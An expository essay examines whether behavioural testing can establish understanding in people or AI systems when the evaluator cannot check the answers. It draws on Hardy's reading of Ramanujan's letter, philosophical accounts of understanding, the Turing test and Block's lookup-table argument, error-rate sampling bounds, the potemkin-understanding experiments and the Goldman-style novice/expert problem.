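# Can Behavioural Evaluation Establish Understanding When Evaluators Cannot Verify the Answers?

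## What is being asked, and what counts as understanding?

Behavioural evaluation means judging a person or an AI system by its answers and actions, without looking at its inner workings. An examiner does this when marking a script, as does a researcher who questions a language model. Usually the evaluator (whoever decides what credit the answers deserve) has an answer key, a record of correct answers fixed before the marking began. Sometimes there is no key and the evaluator cannot verify the answers, meaning that the only reason to believe them is trust in the solver (the person or system being evaluated). A patient with conflicting opinions from two surgeons is in this position, and a mathematician with a long machine-generated proof may be too. The question is what such an evaluator may still conclude.

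### Hardy and the letter from Madras

Early in 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from a stranger, Srinivasa Ramanujan. In the letter, which Hardy printed in his obituary *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), Ramanujan introduced himself as a clerk in the accounts department of the Madras Port Trust, earning £20 a year and without a university education. He enclosed pages of theorems with no proofs. Berndt, in *How much of Ramanujan's work has been lost?*, counts 67 results in the surviving letter, which is missing at least two pages.

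Hardy (1940), in *Ramanujan*, a book of lectures, recalled his first reactions to Ramanujan's letters, using fifteen formulas from them as examples. One was a classical result of Laplace's. Two were definite integrals, a subject in which Hardy was expert. He thought he could prove them and did, though with more trouble than he had expected. Three were continued fractions, expressions in which each denominator contains another fraction, without end. These defeated him completely, and he had never seen anything like them.

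Hardy still believed in Ramanujan's ability. He reasoned that only a mathematician of the highest class could have written the formulas down, and that they had to be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them if they were false. He knew nothing about Ramanujan, so he also considered fraud, but dismissed it because great mathematicians are more common than "thieves or humbugs of such incredible skill". According to the Institute of Mathematical Sciences, Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood began studying the formulas at about nine in the evening and had decided before midnight that their writer was a genius.

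Hardy gave this account in a 1936 lecture, after L. J. Rogers and G. N. Watson had proved the three continued fractions. He was more guarded in his original reply, quoted in MacTutor's *8th February*, where he told Ramanujan that he could not properly judge the value of the work until he had seen proofs of some of it.

He was right to ask. Ramanujan had claimed that a series would give the number of primes below any value up to 100 million, generally with no error and occasionally with an error of 1 or 2. The true count at 100 million is 5,761,455, and the series is off by 97. At 90 million it is off by 228. The series is a superb approximation, but it is less accurate than Ramanujan claimed. Berndt, in *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers*, calls the argument behind Ramanujan's work on primes fascinating but unsound. Another of the fifteen samples, a formula for the coefficients of a series,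 was also false, but it was close enough to the truth to start Hardy and Ramanujan on their joint work on partitions.

That last formula is a problem for Hardy's argument, because it was wrong and yet no humbug would have had the imagination to invent it either. Hardy himself counted it as further evidence of Ramanujan's powers. So the argument from imagination provides much better evidence of an author's ability than of any one theorem's truth, even though the three theorems Hardy applied it to turned out to be true. This is also only one case, famous because Hardy was right about Ramanujan, and nobody has counted the strange letters that impressed a mathematician and came to nothing.

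### Three things to credit

An evaluator in Hardy's position may credit a person or system with three things: answering this question correctly, being reliable (usually right on questions of this kind), and understanding the subject.

Ramanujan's work on primes shows that a solver can get a correct answer without being reliable on the subject or understanding it. Working alone, he correctly found the form of the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes below x as x divided by the logarithm of x. But many of his other results on primes were false. Hardy judged that he did not understand the theory, because real understanding requires mastering the proofs, and these rest on the theory of analytic functions, of which Ramanujan knew nothing. Yet he was a master of continued fractions. A solver's reliability and understanding therefore depend on the field, and success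 in one field is weak evidence about another. Of Hardy's fifteen samples of Ramanujan's work, thirteen have since been proved, one is false and one is misleading, but this good overall record would not have warned a reader that his results on primes were unreliable.

### What philosophers mean by understanding

Here, understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another. A solver shows this by explaining the subject, applying it to new cases and answering questions about what would happen if something were different. *Understanding in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a contrasting case, a student who memorises many facts from a textbook but understands very little.

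The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) sets out several accounts that tie understanding to abilities. For Catherine Elgin, grasping how things connect enables people to draw new inferences and apply what they know to new cases. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and predict how changing one part will affect the others. Stephen Grimm compares what such a person has in mind to a map whose points are variables, where changing the value of one alters the others. Someone who has grasped the map properly can trace those changes. Alison Hills calls the relevant ability cognitive control. Someone may accept on a friend's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have little sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. To understand, on her account, they must be able to work with that relation,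 for example by drawing a variety of inferences from it.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding is more than a set of such abilities, and whether those abilities differ from the ones ordinary knowledge requires. Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa doubt that they differ. Sullivan argues that to know a traffic light is red, a person must already be able to get the colour right had it been green, so ordinary knowledge takes abilities too. Morita (2024) reads her as holding that knowing a proposition already draws on the very abilities Hills lists. If that is right, an examiner testing for understanding is testing for more knowledge of the ordinary kind. Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, keeps a special relation of grasping but explains it by one ability, recognising instances of the properties that appear in an explanation. Grimm (2014), in *Understanding as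 knowledge of causes*, focuses on what the person grasps, which he takes to be causal or other dependence relations in the world rather than propositions about them.

Other philosophers add a condition about history. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose history book is full of errors and whose dyslexia, by a miracle, turns every one of them into a truth. Kvanvig allows that this reader understands the period. Duncan Pritchard holds that one must come by one's grasp in the right way, from a reliable source or method, and sheer luck of this kind rules understanding out. The lucky reader and a reader with a sound book would write the same examination script, so if Pritchard is right there is a component of understanding that the script cannot show. (Whether correct behaviour could ever suffice for understanding is a larger dispute.)

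Two further disagreements affect marking. Linda Zagzebski ties understanding to the ability to give one's reasons, whereas Grimm thinks some understanding is inarticulate. An examiner who follows Zagzebski will mark down a solver like the young Ramanujan, who by Hardy's account had little clear idea of what a proof was. The second disagreement is over whether errors rule out understanding. Elgin points out that Copernicus understood the planets better than the Ptolemaic astronomers did, even though a central claim of his theory, that the Earth's orbit is circular, is false. On her view, even an important wrong answer does not show a lack of understanding. Many epistemologists accept this for peripheral mistakes but resist it for central ones.

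A solver's sense of having understood is weak evidence that it has. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they don't.

### Four positions of an evaluator

How much an evaluator can conclude depends on what they can do with the problem. Hardy could solve the two integrals himself. An evaluator who can do this compares the answer with their own and doesn't have to take it on trust.

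Evaluators can easily check the answers to some problems they cannot solve. Hardy once asked Ramanujan for a number that is the sum of two fourth powers in two different ways, and Ramanujan knew no obvious example. Euler had already found one, 635,318,657, which equals both 158⁴ + 59⁴ and 134⁴ + 133⁴. Few people could discover that by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm it. A written proof can likewise let a competent reader confirm a theorem they could never have proved, which is a good reason to ask for one.

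Often the evaluator can check only parts of the work, or some of its consequences. Multiplication confirms Euler's two sums but doesn't show whether a smaller number would do. In *Hardy to Ramanujan*, Hardy wrote that one outline Ramanujan sent him was too incomplete for a confident opinion but had "all the appearance of being right". The prime formula could be checked through its consequences. The only ones Ramanujan quoted, at 50, 300 and 1,000, showed errors of 0.2 or less, and these checks misled him even though they were correct. Hardy gives a more extreme example, the logarithmic integral, which is a standard approximation to the number of primes. It was too high at every value for which anyone had data, up to a thousand million, and Gauss seems to have believed that it always would be. Littlewood proved in 1912 that the inequality reverses infinitely often, but the reversals occur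 at numbers so large that Hardy doubted anyone would ever know a single instance.

The last case is an evaluator who can check nothing. A reader of Ramanujan's 1913 letter who knew no mathematics could have judged only by his circumstances and manner. He was a clerk with no degree, which would have wrongly suggested that he did not understand the mathematics. His manner was no better a guide, since when Hardy told him that the prime formula was wrong, he replied in *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* that he did not agree.

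The position belongs to the evaluator and the problem together. Hardy moved from one to another as he read down a page.

### Errors, and the weight of evidence

An evaluator commits a false positive by crediting an answer or ability that deserves no credit, and a false negative by refusing credit that is due. *The man who taught infinity*, in The Conversation, recounts that Ramanujan wrote to two other mathematicians before Hardy, and both judged him a crank. These false negatives also show that marker agreement, the extent to which different markers give the same work the same mark, can be perfect when the mark is wrong.

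Validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support an interpretation of a test result. It is a property of the interpretation, not of the test. Ramanujan, for example, lost his college scholarship after failing an examination because his English was weak. The result may have been valid as a finding about his English, but the college used it to decide whether he deserved support as a mathematician, and for that purpose it was worthless.

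To say how strongly a piece of behaviour supports a claim of understanding, one can use the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(behaviour, if the solver understands) ÷ P(behaviour, if the solver does not)

Suppose that 90% of people who understand a subject can answer a certain question fluently, and so can 80% of those who do not. The ratio of these two rates is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.1. Now suppose that 50% of those who understand can complete a harder task, but only 1% of the others can. That ratio is 50. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the prior odds of understanding by the ratio for the result observed. If one candidate in ten understands, the prior odds are 1 to 9. A fluent answer raises the probability of understanding from 10% to about 11%, while completing the harder task raises it to about 85%.

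Success at the feat is strong evidence because the feat is hard to do without understanding, not because it is the harder task for everybody. A task that 5% of those who understand and 4% of those who do not can do is harder still, but its ratio is only 1.25. The effect of failure must be calculated separately. In the example, failing at the feat multiplies the odds of understanding by 0.5 ÷ 0.99, roughly a half, so a candidate who fails may well understand the subject, and an examiner who insists on the feat will produce many false negatives.

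Hardy made the same kind of comparison, without numbers, in his remark about thieves and humbugs. He considered whether great mathematicians were more common than people who could have produced those pages in some other way. Copying was the obvious other way, so the continued fractions, which an expert had never seen anywhere, were stronger evidence than any formula already in print, such as the classical one of Laplace's.

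The 1% in the example was given, but a real evaluator has to estimate it, which takes knowledge of the subject. For example, Ramanujan also found Legendre's theorem on which whole numbers are sums of three squares. To an outsider, this looks as impressive as anything in the letter. Hardy attached little importance to it because he knew that the theorem is quite easy to guess, though hard to prove.

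## Can behaviour show understanding when the answers are known?

An evaluator with an answer key can tell whether each answer is right. It is harder to tell how often the solver would be right on questions it wasn't asked, and whether it understands the subject. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about both for decades, mostly with machines in mind, and have usually assumed that somebody can mark the answers.

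### A conversation as a test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if judges can do no better than chance. Turing thought success was enough to credit a machine with thinking but not necessary, since a thinking machine might fail to pass for a person. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing wanted a jury to judge many times, sometimes with a real person in the machine's place, so that its members could not simply say "It must be a machine" every time. The judge needs no answer key, because any fluent speaker can tell whether a reply makes sense.

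The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a machine could give perfect answers and understand nothing. He imagined himself in a room with a rule book in English, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers. He understands neither the questions nor the answers, and Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than he does. The best-known reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and still not understand a word of Chinese.

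Marking the answers cannot settle this dispute, because both sides agree that the answers are right. Shieber finds Searle's premise, that merely manipulating symbols could never amount to intelligence, "too woolly to argue against". *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) also takes the side opposed to Searle. It argues that when language models write out their steps, their imitation of how people think through a problem can produce new information, and so is reasoning in its own right. Searle could accept that the models produce new information and still deny that they understand it.

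Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes an argument that does not depend on Searle's premise. Block first removed human judges from the test because they are too easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Instead of relying on human judges, Block supposed that someone could define exactly which replies are sensible, in effect giving the evaluator a perfect answer key for every possible conversation.

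He then described a machine that would satisfy the key. The number of conversations that people can type in an hour is enormous but finite. A team of programmers with unlimited time lists every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

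Block was writing about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, but his argument also applies to understanding. He claimed only that looking up the right answers does not count as intelligence, and that behaviour alone cannot rule out that a solver is doing this. He did not require a solver to work as people do, and he accepted that Martians with very different mental processes could be intelligent.

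### Why the table would not fit

Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and asks how much storage it would need. He divides the visible universe into cells about 10⁻³⁵ metres across and lets each hold one bit, because storing anything at a finer scale would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. This gives at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. Allowing for its predictability, English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ plausible texts of n characters. The number of texts reaches 10²⁰⁰, and a table of them no longer fits, at about 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times more than he estimates, a test of about 800 words would be enough to rule out such a table.

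A table of only the conversations that the judge tries would be small, so the argument also depends on random sampling. Shieber borrows this reasoning from interactive proofs, in which a checker puts random challenges to a more powerful prover. He calculates that a solver able to handle no more than half of all possible conversations has about a 1 in 500 chance of handling more than three-quarters of a random sample of 100, and about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance for a sample of 1,000. A solver that passes therefore almost certainly has a general capacity that covers conversations it was not tested on, and no table that fits in the universe could supply that capacity.

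This is a good reply to Block for anyone who has to judge a real machine, but it depends on the judge choosing the questions. Shieber warns of the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well, and someone reading the transcript cannot tell. The reply also depends on someone verifying each sampled answer, which is easy with small talk but may be impossible with a research problem.

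Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have shown that passing the test proves intelligence. Many possible solvers fall between one that stores a complete table and one that understands. *True understanding comes from passing exams*, a forum post about how an AI system might explain things to people, proposes testing the person with one random question from a pool too large to memorise. To prepare, the person would need some kind of compression or understanding. A commenter objected that compression might be enough, for example a table compressed like a zip file. The reply was that a human mind has to use the table, and understanding helps it do that. That reply is much weaker when the solver is a machine with a very large memory.

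The size of the subject also matters. A table of the world's capital cities needs only about 200 entries to pass any test on them.

### How many questions are enough?

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, start by pointing out that people always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. They define a scope of understanding as a set of questions and how likely each is to come up. The scope includes natural rephrasings of each question, so that a solver cannot pass by learning particular wordings. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 0 means the answer is ridiculous. "I don't know" is allowed, and its score depends on the question. It is a good answer to an open problem in mathematics but a terrible one to 1 + 1.

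A solver understands the scope, on this definition, if it meets two conditions:

- its average score over the whole scope is at least a passing grade, for example 0.7;
- the probability that it gives a ridiculous answer to a random question is below a very small limit.

The second condition reflects how people judge one another. A student who gets a third of the questions wrong in ordinary ways may still understand the subject, but one who often says absurd things does not. Leyton-Brown and Shoham set the limit on absurd answers according to how long the solver should go without giving one. For a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without an absurd answer, the limit is about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000.

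Nobody can ask every question in an interesting scope, so the evaluator draws some at random and calculates how far the solver's true performance could plausibly differ from its performance on the sample. Estimating the average score takes relatively few questions. A solver that averages 0.9 on 100 questions has a true average above 0.81, at 95% confidence, and with 10,000 questions the figure rises to 0.89. Showing that ridiculous answers are rare enough takes many more. A thousand answers with no ridiculous ones are still consistent with a rate of 0.3%, six times the limit of 0.05%, and the evaluator needs almost 6,000 such answers to show that the rate is below the limit. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 as a rule of thumb. If a person has to assess each answer at $10 a time, 10,000 answers cost $100,000, and the evaluator must pay again whenever the developer retrains the model.

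Explanations can reduce the number of questions an evaluator needs to ask. If a solver explains a product by giving a sound procedure for multiplication, the evaluator can give it credit for all the multiplications that the procedure covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the example of a scope that is half multiplication and half literature. Once the evaluator has the multiplication procedure, all the remaining questions can be about literature. If the solver gets a third of the literature questions right, each one is then worth about four questions drawn from the whole scope for estimating the average score, and about two for bounding the rate of absurdities.

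They state that the saving rests on two assumptions, that the solver really used the procedure it gave and that it would apply it reliably to every question the procedure covers. Their example shows why a string of plausible words is not enough. In November 2023 they told ChatGPT that B happened during A, that C started after A did, and that C ended before B did, and asked whether B or C started first. The information does not settle the question, but ChatGPT answered that B did. It gave a tidy list of deductions, one of which was that C must have started after B because it ended before B. Developers have since trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) includes the claim that much of this text is not useful and can be removed. If so, the text is a poor record of how the model reached its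 answer and may not provide the missing procedure.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the language models of 2023 and 2024 did not understand any nontrivial subject, but we can infer little about current models from that. Their definition is more durable, though open to dispute. As pragmatists, they hold that a concept has no meaning beyond its observable consequences, so for them a solver that meets both conditions understands, whatever happens inside it. Searle would say that they have defined only a demanding kind of reliability. Whether that reliability amounts to a grasp of the subject depends on which questions are in the scope. Questions about dates and definitions would not test that grasp, but "what if it were different" questions might.

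### What a clean record supports

The simplest case of the sampling calculation is a test without a single error. Suppose that the solver's true error rate is p and the evaluator marks n random questions. The chance that all n answers are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that fits such a record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 299 this gives 0.997%, and 299 is the smallest number of questions that brings it below 1%. So 299 random questions without an error support an error rate under 1% at 95% confidence. The 95% means that a solver with an error rate of 1% or more would answer all 299 correctly less than 5% of the time, not that the error rate has a 95% chance of being under 1%. The result applies only to questions from the scope that the evaluator sampled.

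All of this takes for granted that the evaluator recognises every wrong answer, which is exactly what the answer key provides. Now take the key away and let the evaluator miss a share q of the wrong answers. A wrong answer then shows up in the record only with probability 1 − q, so the rate of recorded errors is p(1 − q). The 299 answers without a recorded error show that this product is under 1%, and the bound on the true error rate becomes

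p < 1% ÷ (1 − q)

| Share of wrong answers missed (q) | Bound from 299 answers with no recorded error | Answers needed to support an error rate under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 598 |
| 0.75 | 4% | 1,197 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | none | no number is enough |

An evaluator who misses three-quarters of the errors can therefore conclude only that the error rate is under 4%, and needs about four times as many questions to lower that bound to 1%. If q is 1, the evaluator would record no errors even if every answer were wrong, so a clean record of any length is no evidence of accuracy.

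This correction is the reference's own calculation, not a published result. It assumes that the evaluator misses each wrong answer independently, with the same probability q, and never marks a correct answer wrong. (When the record is completely clean, the possibility of such false alarms would only make the bound more cautious than necessary.) The assumption about misses is more fragile, because an evaluator who shares a misconception with the solver will miss every error that comes from it. A value of q measured on other people's mistakes, or on errors that a researcher planted, may then be much too low for this solver.

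The values of q in the table are illustrative, and finding realistic ones requires experiments on people who check AI answers. But the formula shows that asking more questions is no substitute for knowing q. An evaluator who doesn't know how many errors they miss can't tell how much evidence 299 clean answers provide, and the same is true of 299,000.

### Definitions without application

A bound on errors is a claim about reliability. Examiners usually want to draw a stronger conclusion from far fewer questions, that a student who answers a dozen well has understood the concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* what justifies that inference and whether it is valid for machines.

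Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake. Formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function that sorts every relevant piece of text into valid and invalid uses, and only one interpretation is correct. The researchers define a keystone as a minimal set of questions for which the correct interpretation is the only one, among those people actually hold, that gives the right answer to every question.

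The keystone rules out only misunderstandings that people actually hold. If language models can misinterpret concepts in ways that no human does, a model may get the whole keystone right and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. An examination designed for people is therefore a valid test only of solvers that err as people do. Ordinary statistics still apply to a model that errs differently, so if it scores 95% on a random sample of examination questions, it should score about 95% on another. However, we cannot infer from its score that it can do everything else that a human with the same score could do.

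A clear definition of a haiku is good evidence that a person understands haikus, because few people who do not understand them could give one. Language models, however, are trained on many definitions. If models that cannot use a concept define it about as well as models that can, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the definition is almost no evidence of understanding.

To see whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined the concept, and the definition served as the keystone. The model then had to use the concept by saying whether an example was an instance of it, producing an instance that met certain constraints, and editing an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance. The researchers, outside experts or a program marked the answers, depending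 on the task. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then recognised that they did not rhyme.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still got 40% of the generation tasks and 40% of the editing tasks wrong. They also misclassified about 28% of the examples, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it doubles the rate so that guessing would score 1. Models that had given a correct definition and also classified several examples correctly did only modestly better on further examples.

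A second experiment tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept or no consistent idea. Each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate session whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so less than 2% of the time. In a third, more general procedure, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded their own answers. The average failure rate was about 31%, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. If both measures captured understanding, one would expect them to rank the models in roughly the same order.

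A forum critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the assumption about people. Students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass examinations, and some can write a haiku without being able to define one. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks, so nobody knows how often people who define these concepts correctly misapply them. They anticipate this objection by arguing that the models made mistakes no human who understood the concept would make, and they give examples, but that is a judgement about selected cases rather than a measured rate. The critique also objects that the doubling makes the failures look worse than they are. This is fair for classification, but the critique also halves the generation and editing rates, which were never doubled. Its author still counts the results as some evidence that the models generalise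 badly, and guesses that people would fail less often.

The lack of a human comparison weakens the claim that these errors are inhuman more than it weakens the finding that models often failed to use concepts they had defined correctly. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are out of date, but the argument about keystones does not depend on them. Under that argument, anyone who gives a machine a human examination must show that its mistakes fall into the same patterns as people's, which requires marking many answers outside the examination. Mancoridis and colleagues could do this because they, or the experts they hired, knew what a sonnet or a dominant strategy was. An evaluator with only the definitions to go on would have credited the models with understanding nearly all 32 concepts.

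### Does it help to look inside?

Anyone who opened up Block's machine would find a list and a search routine, and would see at once that its answers did not show understanding. Internal evidence can therefore settle a question that behaviour leaves open, and Block would have evaluators look for it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham disagree, holding that probing a system's internal state adds nothing useful to observing its competence.

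Recent work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of language models, has made the question more concrete. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that its findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that these models merely imitate patterns in language. Researchers have found internal structures that could support something like the unifying grasp that philosophers associate with understanding. The same models also run many different mechanisms side by side, which differs from how humans think. This would fit the potemkin results, since a system that defines a concept by one mechanism and applies it by another could easily do the first well and the second badly. However, the potemkin experiments did not look inside any model to check whether this happens.

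Beckmann and Queloz add that the findings count against the imitation view only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. Philosophers do not agree on such a theory. Two researchers could examine the same mechanism and disagree about whether the model understands if one identifies understanding with a set of abilities and the other also requires the right history.

It is hard to infer understanding from internal structure, even in a very small system. *AI Mental Models* (2026) describes a small network trained to reproduce how people respond to syllogisms, with a separate pathway intended for deliberation. The researchers could map its activity, remove parts to see the effect, and train it five times to check whether the pattern was stable. They found that different parts had different functions. Yet the network with the deliberation pathway did not perform significantly better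 than a simple network without one. The researchers describe what they found only as "consistent with reasoning-like structure" and do not claim that the model reasons in the full human sense.

Researchers who find a mechanism inside a system must also recognise what it does. This sometimes takes no knowledge of the subject being tested. A person who knows no chemistry could discover that a system was copying its answers from a stored list, and stop crediting it with understanding. Giving credit is harder, because a researcher must know what a valid method for predicting reactions looks like to recognise that a pattern of activity carries one out. An evaluator who cannot verify the answers usually lacks that knowledge.

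## Can someone without the knowledge tell who has it?

An evaluator who only asks questions needs that knowledge too, if an old argument is right. In Plato's *Charmides*, in the 1927 translation by W. R. M. Lamb, Socrates argues that nobody but a doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender. He is talking to Critias, who has defined temperance as a "science of science", a general ability to tell what oneself and other people know. Socrates doubts that this ability would be any use for examining a doctor. His argument runs roughly as follows:

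1. Each branch of knowledge has its own subject, and the subject of medicine is health and disease.
2. To find out whether someone knows medicine, one must therefore examine what he says and does about health and disease.
3. Examining this means judging whether his words are true and his acts are right.
4. Only someone who knows medicine can judge either.
5. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from someone who pretends to be one, or who wrongly thinks he is one.

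Socrates extends the conclusion to every other kind of knowledge. Craftsmen can recognise their fellow craftsmen, and nobody else can.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which is plausible for a diagnosis but less so for a cure, since a patient can tell that the pain has stopped. The third step is also questionable, because an examiner might look for something easier to judge than truth. Socrates himself was famous for questioning people about subjects he claimed not to know. If he could justifiably draw conclusions from their answers, it was because he relied only on what they accepted.

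### Examining a pretender

Aristotle thought that a person without knowledge of a subject can examine someone who pretends to have it. He treated this as a branch of dialectic, which is argument by question and answer. Every subject has consequences that people can know without knowing the theory, but that anyone who knows the theory must know, so someone who gets these wrong does not know the theory. The questioner can also use principles common to all subjects, such as that a statement and its denial cannot both be true, so Aristotle says even amateurs can roughly test people who claim knowledge.

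Suppose a man who claims to be a doctor says that a certain fever never lasts more than a week, that his patient has this fever, and that she has had it for a month. Anyone can see that at least one of these statements is false, though not which one. *The Aristotelian elenchus*, a study of Aristotle's use of refutation, describes an account on which dialectical refutation has the same limit. It shows that an answerer whose views conflict lacks knowledge of any of them, but it does not show that any particular view is false.

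A contradiction proves that some answer is wrong, but it doesn't necessarily show that the solver is ignorant of the subject. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system from which Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic, yet Frege understood logic better than almost anyone alive. A contradiction is stronger evidence of ignorance when it is elementary.

Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that a man is a doctor than a contradiction is that he is pretending. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of doctors and 40% of pretenders contradict themselves during an hour of questioning. A contradiction then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 ÷ 0.40, or 0.05, and lowers the probability that he is a doctor from 50% to about 5%. An hour without a contradiction has a ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, and raises the probability from 50% to only about 62%.

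More hours of questioning would help expose a pretender if each one gave him a fresh chance to slip, though not someone with a coherent but false theory. Grundmann observes in *Experts* that people have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy, and that their pupils could apply what they learned to new cases. A good astrologer can explain a horoscope, cast a new one and say what would be different if the client had been born in March. He grasps how the parts of astrology depend on one another, so an examiner who tests only for consistency will not discover that the stars have no effect on the client.

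### Answers that anyone can check later

To catch the astrologer, the examiner must be able to compare the astrologer's answers with the world. Plato's fourth step rules this out for anyone who lacks the knowledge. Goldman (2001), in an earlier paper also called *Experts*, argues that laypeople can sometimes do it. He considers a layperson who must choose between two putative experts who disagree, such as opposing witnesses at a trial, and who has no opinion of their own worth relying on. He defines an expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a field and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. This definition is closer to reliability than to understanding, because such a person need not be able to explain anything.

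Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. The same statement may be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is a forecast of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. A layperson in 2000 could only have guessed whether it was true, but on the day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. If someone's forecasts of this kind repeatedly come true, a layperson can infer, without learning any astronomy, that the forecaster has some special way of knowing.

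Few people know how to fix a broken air-conditioning system, but they can tell when it is working again. Goldman adds that luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks a medicine that works from tens of thousands. The patient might have recovered anyway, so Goldman has the layperson check whether treated patients recover faster than untreated ones, which takes more than one case.

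Once laypeople have verified a few experts in this way, they can give some credit to the people those experts train or recommend. Goldman lists five sources of evidence about experts and thinks track records may be the best. The others are the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts (including their credentials), and evidence of their interests and biases.

However, some successes are not visible to a non-expert. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out that a driver can tell that new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. He also notes that a user can see that ChatGPT has broken down if it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But that check would not catch a false answer that is well written.

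Grundmann says that history, mathematics and philosophy do not make the kind of predictions Goldman needs, which are ones a novice can check later. This is too strong for mathematics, since a clerk with enough time could have refuted Ramanujan's claim about primes by counting them. Still, someone who cannot follow the proof of a general theorem may have no later event to check it against.

Even a perfect record does not establish understanding. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but whose friend Andrew, a world-famous mathematician, answers any question at once. Max's answers are almost always true, yet he is not an expert, because he cannot do any of the mathematics himself. An evaluator who sees only his answers would credit him with Andrew's ability. Block's chess player, who relays the moves of two grandmasters, is a similar case. Max's record justifies confidence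 in his next answer, as long as Andrew stays available.

Grundmann also thinks a real expert can lack understanding. His example is Ramanujan, whom he considers extremely reliable despite the missing proofs. That description fits Ramanujan's work on continued fractions better than his work on primes.

### Judging an expert by the argument

When there is no track record, a layperson may have to judge by the arguments. Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In direct justification, the listener has grounds for accepting the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion. This amounts to verifying the answer, which a layperson usually cannot do in a technical dispute.

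In indirect justification, the listener judges the speaker's performance. Suppose one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence her opponent brings, and the opponent never rebuts hers. The best explanation may be that she knows more, and if so, her conclusion is more likely to be true. Goldman also gives a little weight to quick, smooth replies, but warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses produce them without having the knowledge.

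Levy thinks this warning applies to the whole method. A layperson can count rebuttals but cannot judge their quality, so a well-prepared debater will outshine any expert who is not a skilled debater. Levy cites Alexander Guerrero, who has proposed his own criteria for choosing experts. Guerrero's point is that convincing replies indicate familiarity with the issues and rhetorical skill, not expertise. Grundmann also gives debating skill no substantial weight.

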